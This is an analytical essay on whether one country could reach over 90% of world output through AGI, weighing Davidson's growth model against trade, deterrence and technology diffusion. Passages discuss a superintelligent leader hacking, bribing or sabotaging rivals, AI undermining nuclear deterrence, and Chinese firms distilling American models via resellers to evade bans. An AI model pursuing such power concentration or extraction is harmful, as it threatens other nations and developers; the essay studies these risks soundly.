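# Could one country outgrow the world through AI? Trade and the spread of technology as objections

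## How could one country's economy outgrow all the others combined?

A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything it produces in a year. The United States produces about 25% of the world total and China about 20%, and such shares usually take decades to change much. Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do essentially all the mental and physical work people do, could change them far more. The first country to have AGI might grow so fast, for so long, that it ended up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

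Tom Davidson examined whether one country could do this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay published on 20 August 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI. He defined outgrowing the world as reaching more than 90% of world output, or more than 99% in a stronger version, through economic growth alone. Davidson called the essay speculative and tentative. He limited it to economics, deliberately setting aside whether a country could win dominance by military means and whether other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead.

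### Growth that speeds up

Under exponential growth, output rises by the same percentage every year, so two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. In Davidson's example, the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

Growth rates stay fairly steady today partly because a country can spend its output on more machines but not on creating more workers, so each extra machine per worker adds a little less than the one before. AGI would remove that limit, because factories could build robots and data centres could run more copies of an AI system. This extra labour would produce more output, which could pay for still more labour. On its own, this feedback loop might only give fast growth at a steady rate, since doubling both the machines and the workforce roughly doubles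 production. But there is already a second loop, because a bigger economy pays for more research, and better technology makes every machine and worker more productive. Davidson expects the two loops together to make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises and each doubling of output takes less time than the last.

The Forethought essay uses a simple equation for this:

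Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds growth. The growth rate at any moment works out as k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. (The curve is a hyperbola.)

Now put two countries of different sizes on this curve. Turning the equation upside down gives 1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt, which means that the reciprocal of output falls by k every year, whatever the country's size. The difference between the two countries' reciprocals therefore never changes. Divide that difference by k and the result is the time lead, the number of years the smaller country needs to reach the point where the larger one is now:

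T = (1/k)(1/Y_small − 1/Y_large)

The follower stays exactly T years behind the leader. But as growth accelerates, output grows by a larger factor in T years, so the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's rises without limit.

Davidson's worked example starts with a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the follower's. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the follower needs roughly 14 years to make up the difference. Suppose that both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years. Fourteen years then hold seven doublings, and the leader's output is 2⁷, or 128, times the follower's. That is more than 99% of what the two produce between them. The general rule is

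ratio of outputs = 2^(time lead ÷ doubling time)

The rule assumes a constant doubling time over the whole lead, which overstates the gap if the leader has only just reached a two-year doubling. On the hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the leader's last three doublings took eight, four and two years. Its economy therefore grew by a factor of eight over those 14 years, not 128.

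| Doubling time | Ratio of outputs once that pace has lasted 14 years | Leader's share of the pair's output | Ratio when the hyperbola first reaches that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 2 | 67% | 2 |
| 7 years | 4 | 80% | 3 |
| 2 years | 128 | 99.2% | 8 |
| 1 year | 16,384 | 99.99% | 15 |

If the acceleration continues, this correction gives the follower very little extra time. The hyperbola goes from the factor of eight to the factor of 128 in under two years, and by then a doubling takes about six weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limit of technology, for physical infrastructure as well as AI labour. If growth settled at a two-year doubling instead, the leader would have to sustain that rate for the full 14 years.

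The gap between the two largest economies is smaller than in the example. The American economy is about a quarter larger than the Chinese one, which is a lead of about seven and a half years at 3% growth. If the lead stayed that long while both economies kept doubling every two years, the American economy would become about 14 times as large as the Chinese one. If they kept doubling every year, it would become nearly 190 times as large.

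In this model, each country grows only on its own output, whereas countries that trade would grow more like a single economy. Followers have to invent everything themselves, though in practice they can copy. The equation also has no physical limits, so it gives infinite output at t = 1/(kY₀), which is about 33 years away for an economy now growing at 3%. Real output can't be infinite, so it has to level off at some point, and the follower then reaches the leader's level T years after the leader does. Davidson accepts that such a lead would be temporary unless the leader used it to take something lasting, such as the energy and materials of the solar system. The follower doesn't get poorer in the meantime, and it reaches every level of output that the leader reached, but later.

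### Would growth speed up at all?

Most economists do not expect AGI to raise growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI industry and policy experts, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year. The researchers also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, which comes close to AGI as defined above. Even in that scenario, the economists' median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5%.

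*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, attributes the economists' views mostly to delay and bottlenecks. Electrification and the personal computer took decades to show up in productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and their 80% range for growth within it ran from 1% to 7%.

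Under the rule above, these figures give the argument almost no support. At 3.5% growth a year, output doubles in about 20 years, and a 14-year lead gives a factor of 1.6, barely more than the 1.5 the leader started with. At 7%, the factor is 2.6. Davidson's two-year doubling means growth of 41% a year.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Economic theorists are split on the same point. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two recent lines of work. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti stress "weak links". If an economy needs many different tasks done together, the ones that improve slowly hold back total output, however cheap the rest become. Davidson and three co-authors found in a 2026 model that growth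 could still run away despite such bottlenecks, if automation spreads from task to task quickly enough.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they show that a standard textbook growth model produces explosive growth with innocuous-looking numbers. But they doubt that the necessary assumptions will all hold at once. For instance, automation would have to be fast and economy-wide, and people would have to keep spending their money on what machines make, when they might prefer to spend it on scarce goods or the company of other people. They consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, think 4–5% more reasonable, and have bet that American growth per head will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and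 Davidson's argument doesn't specify a date, so it could still be correct even if they are right.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure. It models three paths for the American economy to 2030, and in the most extreme one growth reaches 15% a year. That pace doubles the economy every 4.5 years, according to the paper's public companion, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. If it lasted for 14 years, Davidson's 50% lead would become roughly a ninefold one, or about 90% of the two countries' combined output. But the scenario stops at 2030, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to it. Their model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and cannot generate runaway growth driven by research, the two things Davidson's argument depends on most, so it is poor evidence against his argument as well as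 for it.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for RAND, a policy research organisation, includes both robot labour and AI researchers. Across many simulations, growth was on average 3.8 percentage points a year higher with autonomous AI than with AI that remains a tool. Where AI made up at least 90% of the research workforce, the advantage by 2045 was at least 25 points. The gap between these two figures gives a fair idea of how much depends on whether people remain a bottleneck in research.

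### Would economic dominance amount to domination?

Davidson argues that a country with 99% of world output could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow "complete world domination". This route would appeal to a country that wanted such an advantage because it would involve no aggression and break no international norms.

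In a letter that Davidson later published, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States dominates neither country. Before nuclear weapons, a state's power to resist coercion ultimately depended on its population and economy. A state with a second-strike capability, meaning it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one, no longer needs to match its opponent's wealth, because it can threaten unbearable damage over any issue that matters enough to it.

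The North Korean figure is awkward for the argument. A ratio of 1,000 is well beyond Davidson's 128, and it has not bought obedience.

Davidson conceded that this was an oversight and offered two replies. The first concerns the very long run. If the leading country goes on to settle space, Russia and North Korea will hold a tiny fraction of all resources whether or not anyone can coerce them on Earth. Davidson admitted that this is not quite Bostrom's definition, and the difference matters: a country can own most of the solar system and still be unable to tell Moscow what to do. The second reply is that so large an economic lead would bring an equally large technological one, which would at some point let the leader disable its rivals' second strike. Davidson called this more speculative. (Another reader went further and argued that a country with most of its industry off the planet would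 have little to fear from a nuclear attack.)

The second reply is stronger, because the comparison with North Korea today involves weapons and defences that have changed fairly slowly. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article called "The end of mutual assured destruction?" and discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. As their interviewer, Rodriguez, summarises their view, they too accept that a state could become unrivalled in its power to coerce others if AI undermined deterrence, for example by finding and destroying all of an adversary's nuclear weapons. For them, the open question is whether AI will give any state that ability. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, finds this more plausible and argues that a large lead in AI could revive the old idea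 of a disarming first strike.

Much of this depends on submarines, which are hard to find and so carry the weapons most likely to survive an attack. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. They offer this as an illustration and stress that nobody can yet measure how much AI will accelerate such science. Still, it shows how a time lead could matter militarily in the same way as it does economically, since a one-year lead at ten times the speed equals ten years of progress at the old pace.

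If the second reply works, though, the economic route becomes less distinctive. The leader would dominate because it could disarm its rivals, and they would have reason to act before it could. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case of two nations, one permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker nation has little to gain from attacking. If it expects them to give its rival a sudden and decisive advantage, it may prefer attacking now to being in a worse position later. Every nuclear-armed rival of a country visibly on its way to 99% of world output would face that choice while its deterrent still worked.

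## Would trade keep the rest of the world level?

Countries that trade grow more like a single economy, so Davidson argues that the relevant size is that of the trading bloc, a group of countries that trade freely with one another and can limit trade with outsiders.

This would put a country that tried to pull ahead alone at a disadvantage. In a simplified case in the Forethought essay, every country gets AGI at the same moment, and the US, with 25% of world output, stops trading while the countries producing the other 75% keep trading with each other. The larger group grows three times as fast from the start. On Davidson's hyperbola, the US economy would have grown by only 50% when the other group's output reached infinity.

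### Why half of world output is the threshold

Davidson replies that the argument still works for any country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output, because it could refuse to trade with everyone else and still outgrow them. It might not even have to refuse, because the terms a party can demand depend on what it gets if negotiations fail. A leader with more than half of world output would outgrow the rest without a deal, so it can turn down any terms that would end its lead. A country with less than half would see its share shrink towards zero without a deal, so it has little bargaining power.

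In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson doubts that the US could start with a 25% share and pass half by making separate trade deals with members of the other bloc. He thinks the US would have a weak alternative if talks failed, and that an obvious, fair-looking bargain would leave everyone's share unchanged. He adds that a century of American trade has not given the US a majority.

The 50% figure assumes that all the excluded countries trade with one another. If they split into rival groups, the leader only has to be larger than the largest group. The bargaining argument also assumes that each side negotiates as one party. American companies would instead sell to foreign companies in separate deals, and those sales carry technology abroad.

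A bare majority is also much weaker than a large one. In Davidson's model, the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's, minus one, rises in proportion to the leader's output. To reach a given ratio, the leader therefore has to grow by a factor of

(target ratio − 1) ÷ (starting ratio − 1)

Producing 90% of world output means a ratio of 9.

| Leader's starting share | Starting ratio | Growth needed to reach 90% |
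|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 196-fold |
| 55% | 1.22 | 36-fold |
| 60% | 1.5 | 16-fold |
| 67% | 2 | 8-fold |
| 73% | 2.67 | 4.8-fold |

The differences in calendar time are small because the last doublings on the hyperbola come quickly. An economy that starts at 3% growth needs about 26 years to grow 4.8-fold and 33 years to grow 196-fold. But to get from 51% to 90%, a leader's growth must keep accelerating until its economy is nearly 200 times its starting size, and physical limits might stop it well before that.

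### Britain's rise as a precedent

No country produces half of world output today. To argue that one could, Davidson points to Britain, whose share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Multiplying the American share by eight would give 200%, so he applies the eightfold increase to the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's. The American ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, or just under 73% of the total. China's goes from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds. Davidson thinks it especially plausible that China would produce most of world output if developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) takes a massive industrial build-out.

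Britain's rise is weak support for the idea that one country could outgrow the world. Its share of world output grew over four centuries, more than half of them before the industrial revolution, and never came near a majority. Its output grew only about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world's, and at that pace the US would need some 200 years to reach half of world output. Britain was also conquering an empire for much of the period, while Davidson is looking for a peaceful route.

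But the US would only have to triple its output relative to everyone else's, not increase it eightfold, to reach half of the world total. It would pass half in about ten years if other countries grew at 3% a year and it grew at 15%, the peak rate in the most extreme scenario Korinek and colleagues modelled. If it instead grew at 3.5%, the economists' median forecast for 2050 in a world with rapid AI progress, it would take more than two centuries. The British case can't show which of these is more likely, and the faster path also requires other countries to go without the technology for a decade.

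### Do the United States and its allies already have a majority?

An alliance might not have to wait, because Davidson finds that the shares of the US, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia add up to just over half. The margin is thin, so the sum is worth repeating with newer figures.

The table does so with projections for 2026 from the October edition of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The totals for the alliance are a new calculation that neither Davidson nor the IMF has published. Market exchange rates convert each country's output into dollars at the current price of its currency. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for differences in how much a dollar buys in each country.

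| Share of world output | Davidson's figures | 2026, market exchange rates | 2026, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 25.5% | 14.6% |
| European Union | 15% | 17.8% | 13.8% |
| Japan | 4% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Canada | 2% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Australia | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| **These six together** | **50.5%** | **53.6%** | **36.0%** |
| The six plus South Korea and Taiwan | | 56.2% | 38.7% |
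| All advanced economies | | 58.0% | 39.1% |
| China | 20% | 16.8% | 19.9% |

At market exchange rates, there is still a majority, slightly larger than Davidson thought, but at PPP there is none. Even together, the economies that the IMF classes as advanced produce only 39% of the world total by that measure, and they would need India and another large country, such as Indonesia, to get past half.

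Market rates show what a country can buy abroad, so they are the better guide when countries compete to buy chips or minerals. But a bloc that stops trading can use only what it produces, and PPP comes closer to measuring that. PPP also counts services such as haircuts and restaurant meals, which don't help build robots. Davidson's threshold is for a bloc that doesn't trade with outsiders, so the PPP figure is a problem for his argument. His best defence is that the outsiders might not unite. China and Russia together produce about 23% of world output at PPP, and the six would still have a much larger combined economy than those two if India, Brazil and others joined neither side.

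The six may not keep their majority at market rates either. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) projects that advanced economies will grow by 1.5% in 2031, and emerging and developing ones by 4%. If growth stays near those rates and exchange rates don't move, the six's share will drop below half in under a decade, unless AI changes the pattern first.

Which country is ahead depends on the measure. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a ranking based on the IMF's market-rate figures, puts American output at $32.64 trillion and Chinese output at $21.55 trillion. That makes the American economy about 50% larger, a bigger lead than the rounded shares of 25% and 20% imply. At PPP, the Chinese economy is more than a third larger than the American one, so China would be the leader under the growth equation.

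### No country is self-sufficient

These calculations treat all output as interchangeable, as though a billion dollars' worth of wheat could replace a billion dollars' worth of chip-making equipment. An economy needs many different things to keep growing, including roads, solar panels, robots and chips, and no country makes them all. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced processors. Davidson imagines the US having to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could produce more chips.

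He accepts that breaking off trade would cause large economic losses, but doubts that those losses would stop the US from outgrowing other countries. Suppose the US has passed half of world output and suddenly stops trading, and output everywhere falls to a third of what it was. The US still has more than half of what remains and is still on course to outgrow everyone else. Because it could fall back on this outcome, the US might negotiate a deal that spares everyone the losses and still lets it outgrow the rest of the world.

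The example works because both sides suffer equal damage, but the leader could suffer more. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its previous level while everyone else fell to half of theirs, the two sides would be level and the leader would lose its majority. A leader with 73% would keep its majority after the same losses, but the six allies, with at most 53.6%, have almost no room for a loss larger than the outsiders'. They would keep ASML, since the Netherlands is in the European Union, but could lose TSMC, since Taiwan is not on Davidson's list.

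Davidson thinks gradual decoupling is more likely than a sudden break. The leader would replace foreign suppliers one at a time, so its output would never fall, though it would grow more slowly than with full trade. This seems right about the effect on the leader's own economy. But gradual decoupling would also give other countries years of warning, in which they could build their own replacements or form a bloc.

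Davidson argues that a country might accept such a loss on purpose if growth were already very fast, because its economy would soon recover. Recovering from a threefold fall takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 37 years at 3% growth, 19 months if output doubles every year, and 11 days if it doubles every week. These figures make the argument look a little stronger than it is, because in Davidson's model a smaller economy also grows more slowly. An economy that had been doubling every year would need three or four years to recover, which is still a small sacrifice for lasting dominance. Recovery takes less time as growth speeds up, so a leader has reason to delay cutting off trade, but other countries can learn from its technology while trade continues.

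### Suppliers that can afford to wait

Davidson later added a difficulty of his own in an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They were discussing a company that gets far ahead in AI, but the point applies equally to a country. Such a company would move fastest by working with firms that already have the machines and know-how. If its AI systems and ASML's engineers together designed a much better chip-making machine, it isn't obvious who would get the profit. ASML could demand a large share or, if the terms were poor, wait six months and deal with the second-placed AI developer. If the leader tried to do without ASML, it would lose time, and the runner-up could team up with ASML and recover part of the gap.

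Kokotajlo did not think this would change much. He argued that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML in a hostile takeover, or offer ASML's suppliers huge sums and build its own machines in under six months. It could also hack ASML for its data, or bribe employees and perhaps board members. He added that ASML is about as close to a monopoly as any supplier gets, and that the firms providing robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing would find it much harder to hold out together.

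Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases for the leader, but thought many other links in the chip supply chain had monopolies about as strong as TSMC's. He didn't expect hacking to work, because these firms already guard against it and keep their secrets in people's heads and on machines with no internet connection. Going around ASML to its suppliers would take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of those suppliers' output.

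Davidson's argument is stronger as long as the leader has a close rival. If six months are worth as much to the leader as Kokotajlo believes, the leader should be willing to pay ASML a great deal to avoid losing them. But ASML loses its bargaining power if it has nobody else to sell to. A leader that could keep everyone else from developing superintelligence for years, for instance by sabotage, would leave ASML unable to wait for another buyer. Davidson called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument. However, sabotage, hacking and bribery are crimes or acts of aggression, and the idea of outgrowing the world economically was interesting because it required neither.

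Kokotajlo also pointed out that European colonisers built factories, mines and railways across Africa, America and India, often through trade, yet Europe still pulled ahead. Davidson found the comparison chilling and accepted that a leader with superhuman powers of persuasion and strategy might capture most of the gains, and that military pressure might help, as it did under colonialism. Without such powers, much of the money would go to suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and elsewhere, so it is easier to imagine an alliance outgrowing the world than the US doing so alone.

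### What would stop the winners from splitting again?

Members of an alliance could later exclude one another, a problem that a single country might avoid. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the other 25, and so on. If every round leaves the smallest possible majority, only two people remain after seven rounds. Anyone invited to join the first 51 could foresee this and might prefer a world in which nobody excludes anybody. Countries in a trading bloc could reason in the same way.

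Davidson gives four reasons why this might not stop them. They might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do even though a successful coup makes another more likely. They might use AI to make binding promises never to split. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold them together without giving any smaller group a similar reason to break away. And if a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop 51% of its economy from leaving the other 49% behind. Davidson finds the last two reasons most convincing.

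The point about government holds for a country that already has more than half of world output and a government that stays in control. One reader questioned whether the government would stay in control. If AI made a small elite vastly richer than everyone else, the state might lose the power to hold the country together, since governments have so far drawn much of that power from their populations. Elsewhere in his essay, Davidson considers it possible that a group could seize the state, and such a group would be even better placed to exclude its fellow citizens. The point also doesn't apply to an alliance, which has no common government.

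That leaves mainly ideology to keep the US and its allies together. It could well do so while they face a powerful authoritarian rival, but once they had outgrown that rival, they would lose their main reason for sticking together. A reader of the Forethought newsletter also warned against distinguishing too sharply between the US and authoritarian countries, given the Trump administration's conduct. The US should worry about the precedent as much as anyone. It produces about 48% of the six allies' combined output at market exchange rates and 40% at PPP, so by the logic of the 51 and the 49, the other five could one day leave it behind.

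## Would sales, copying and theft spread the technology, and could a country stop them?

Davidson finds this objection the most convincing. A country at the technological frontier has to discover everything for itself, which is slow and expensive, while a country behind it can adopt what others have worked out and so grow faster than the leader for a time. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it is how Japan and China both grew much faster than the US during the twentieth century.

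Davidson's equation assumes that the leader's time lead stays fixed. If followers can copy, that lead shrinks, and so does the leader's advantage in output. But catch-up growth has often been slow and incomplete. After more than four decades of catching up, China's output per person is still well under half the American level.

### How a follower copies the leader

Competitors can copy some advances without access to the leader's technology, because companies advertise their results. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The announcement included a chart showing that o1 did better when it used more computing power on a question. Davidson thinks this information alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, and Davidson says the company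 copied American training techniques and improved on them.

Rivals with paid access to a model can also collect its answers and train their own model on them, a technique known as distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the results of one expensive query could be reused this way.

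In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests to American models since late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies used grey-market resellers to get around regional bans and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. One of the six, Moonshot AI, allegedly used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

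The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek also conflicts with the release dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, but GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, so it can only have helped with later versions.

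American companies could widen the gap by shutting the distillers out if Washington is right, but doing so would achieve much less if the other two sources are right. Either way, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, and the Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on other people's breakthroughs. But the objection requires only that followers stay close behind the leader.

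Selling physical goods can also spread the technology, because anyone who buys a chip, phone or robot can take it apart. Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting a few. This is probably where he is too pessimistic about stopping the spread. ASML has sold its most advanced machines to chipmakers for years and still has no competitor, because a finished machine doesn't reveal everything about how to make its parts.

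Davidson thinks spying and hacking are hard to prevent, but suspects that they account for only a small part of the spread of technology and that sales and publications matter more. Kokotajlo expects, and Davidson agrees, that spying will decline sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know the important secrets.

### How far behind are the followers?

So far, AI has spread within months. Many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open model's lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

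Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind, judging by the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

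These leads are short by the standards of Davidson's argument. If two economies were otherwise equal and output doubled every two years, a 93-day lead would make the leader's output only 9% larger than the other's. For the same lead to give the leader 90% of their combined output, output would have to double about once a month.

The figures support the objection, but they compare only publicly available models. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A copied model also needs chips to run on, and catching up on chips requires factories, which take far longer to build than a model takes to download. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. If both countries used their chips equally well, China could run only about a seventh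 as many copies of the same model. Davidson's feedback loop depends on how much AI labour a country has as well as how good it is, so this gap in chips seriously weakens the objection.

On the other hand, people in other countries use much of the computing done on chips in the US. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (2026), notes that the US accounts for only 19% of the traffic to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

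### American AI in German factories

Davidson expects this pattern to continue after AGI. AI labour is worth most when combined with manual workers, factories, machines and raw materials, and most of those are outside the US. American AI companies would therefore have a lot to gain from selling their services abroad.

In his example, American superintelligent systems show German workers how to use existing German factories to build new and better robots, which then build the next generation in Germany. If this happens in many countries, most of the new machines, and the machines they go on to build, will be outside the US. The US government could ban American AI companies from selling this help abroad, but the companies would lose much of their revenue, and their customers might turn to Chinese competitors. A German manufacturer could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka puts about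 three months behind the best public American models.

How the profits are divided depends on how many companies sell the AI. A single American seller could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains. Several sellers would compete on price, and the German companies that own the factories might then keep most of the gains. There are currently several sellers. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). One reader of Davidson's essay doubted that competition would help the Germans much, since a few superintelligent sellers could coordinate to keep prices high unless regulation stopped them.

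The number of sellers also affects whether German companies can use American AI to copy American products. If one company controls the best AI and also invents all the new products, it has a strong reason to stop customers from using its AI to copy those products. But if it only sells AI, while other American companies invent the products, it earns money from German imitators as well as American inventors. Davidson thinks the government would then have to step in to protect the inventors' profits.

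Even with a monopoly, American companies could earn enormous profits abroad without the US outgrowing the world in Davidson's sense, because GDP counts output where production takes place. A robot factory in Germany adds to German GDP even if Americans own it, and the German government can tax it. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's machines and buildings. He estimates that these are worth about $400 trillion in total, so buying half of them at $1 trillion a year would take 200 years.

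Kokotajlo accepted that taxes and payments for labour and materials would bring other countries a substantial share of the money, provided the leader let them collect taxes. But he thought the leader would keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell the second-best, so other countries could become rich and still be unable to buy the most advanced technology. This is a good reply if the leader has no close rival, as in his discussion with Davidson about ASML. If there are several sellers at the frontier, one that holds back its best products risks losing customers to another.

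### Why a government would have to ban profitable sales

Companies make most trade deals, and a sale that benefits both sides can still reduce the leading country's share of world output. Economists call such an effect on people outside a deal an externality.

Suppose the US produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output, and an American company sells a new robot to a German one. Each company gains one unit. Other foreign companies learn from the robot how to build something similar and gain two units between them. American output rises to 61, but world output rises to 104, so the American share falls from 60% to 58.7%.

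To keep its 60% share, the US would need 2.4 of the four extra units, but it receives only one. The German buyer can't pay the other 1.4 units, because it gains only one unit from the deal. The other foreign companies would have to contribute, even though they weren't part of the deal. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson says that such payments should be possible in principle but would require a lot of very impressive coordination. Without them, a government determined to dominate has to ban a sale that makes its own country richer.

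Davidson notes that the ban could benefit the country much later. If world output eventually levels off, a country with a larger share of it might end up richer than it would have been with open trade, but it might end up poorer if trade would have let world output level off at a higher point.

Distillation is a partial exception, because the company selling access is helping to train its own competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use. The security agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Although the government and the companies both want to prevent distillation, distillers have still gained access, partly because resellers hide who is using the model.

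### Who could stop the spread?

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could stop the technology from spreading only if it had more than half of world output, would accept a loss of income, was well coordinated internally and made a large, sustained effort. The US does not meet these conditions today. It produces about a quarter of world output, and its companies compete with one another for foreign customers. Davidson also thinks many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone, including themselves, poorer for the sake of dominance.

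He suggests two kinds of actor that might make the effort anyway. One is a small group that has seized power in a coup. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group could block sales without persuading officials or companies. But the coup would not raise the country's share of world output, and it could easily drive away allies whose output the group needed.

The other is a bloc, such as the US and its allies, trying to outgrow authoritarian countries for ideological or security reasons. A bloc wouldn't have to stop as much of the technology's spread, because Germany would be inside it and robots in German factories would add to its output. Davidson sees American export controls on AI chips as a first step in this direction, and thinks restricting access to AGI as well might be enough.

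The US introduced those controls in October 2022 and is still closing gaps in them. In November 2026, the Trump administration issued rules against remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says the rules restrict sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and require licences for five more countries. These are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The aim is to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there over the internet.

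The licence rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion involving Nvidia and Singapore.

The controls weaken the objection because they show that the US will give up sales to hold China back, and chips are what China would most need to turn copied models into a large AI workforce. But to keep chips from China, the US now also has to police sales to several countries it might want as partners. One is Indonesia, which could help a bloc of advanced economies reach a majority of world output at purchasing power parity.

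Other American policies help the technology spread. In their January 2026 paper, the White House economists describe the administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". They don't cover AGI, so this isn't a plan to outgrow the world, but they treat foreign sales as a success, while under Davidson's argument they would often be a leak. They also praise Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. Such a group could become a trading bloc, though democracy would not be its shared ideology. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, so American developers can still give them away.

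Davidson thinks a China-led bloc could also outgrow the world if China ends up leading in AI. For now, Chinese companies such as Moonshot publish the weights of their leading models rather than guarding them. Publishing may help a follower win users, and China could change course if it took the lead.

AI companies might also limit the spread of their technology themselves, out of concern for safety. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, so keeping models internal would close one of the main channels without a government ban. It would also make the real gap longer than Raschka's 93 days.

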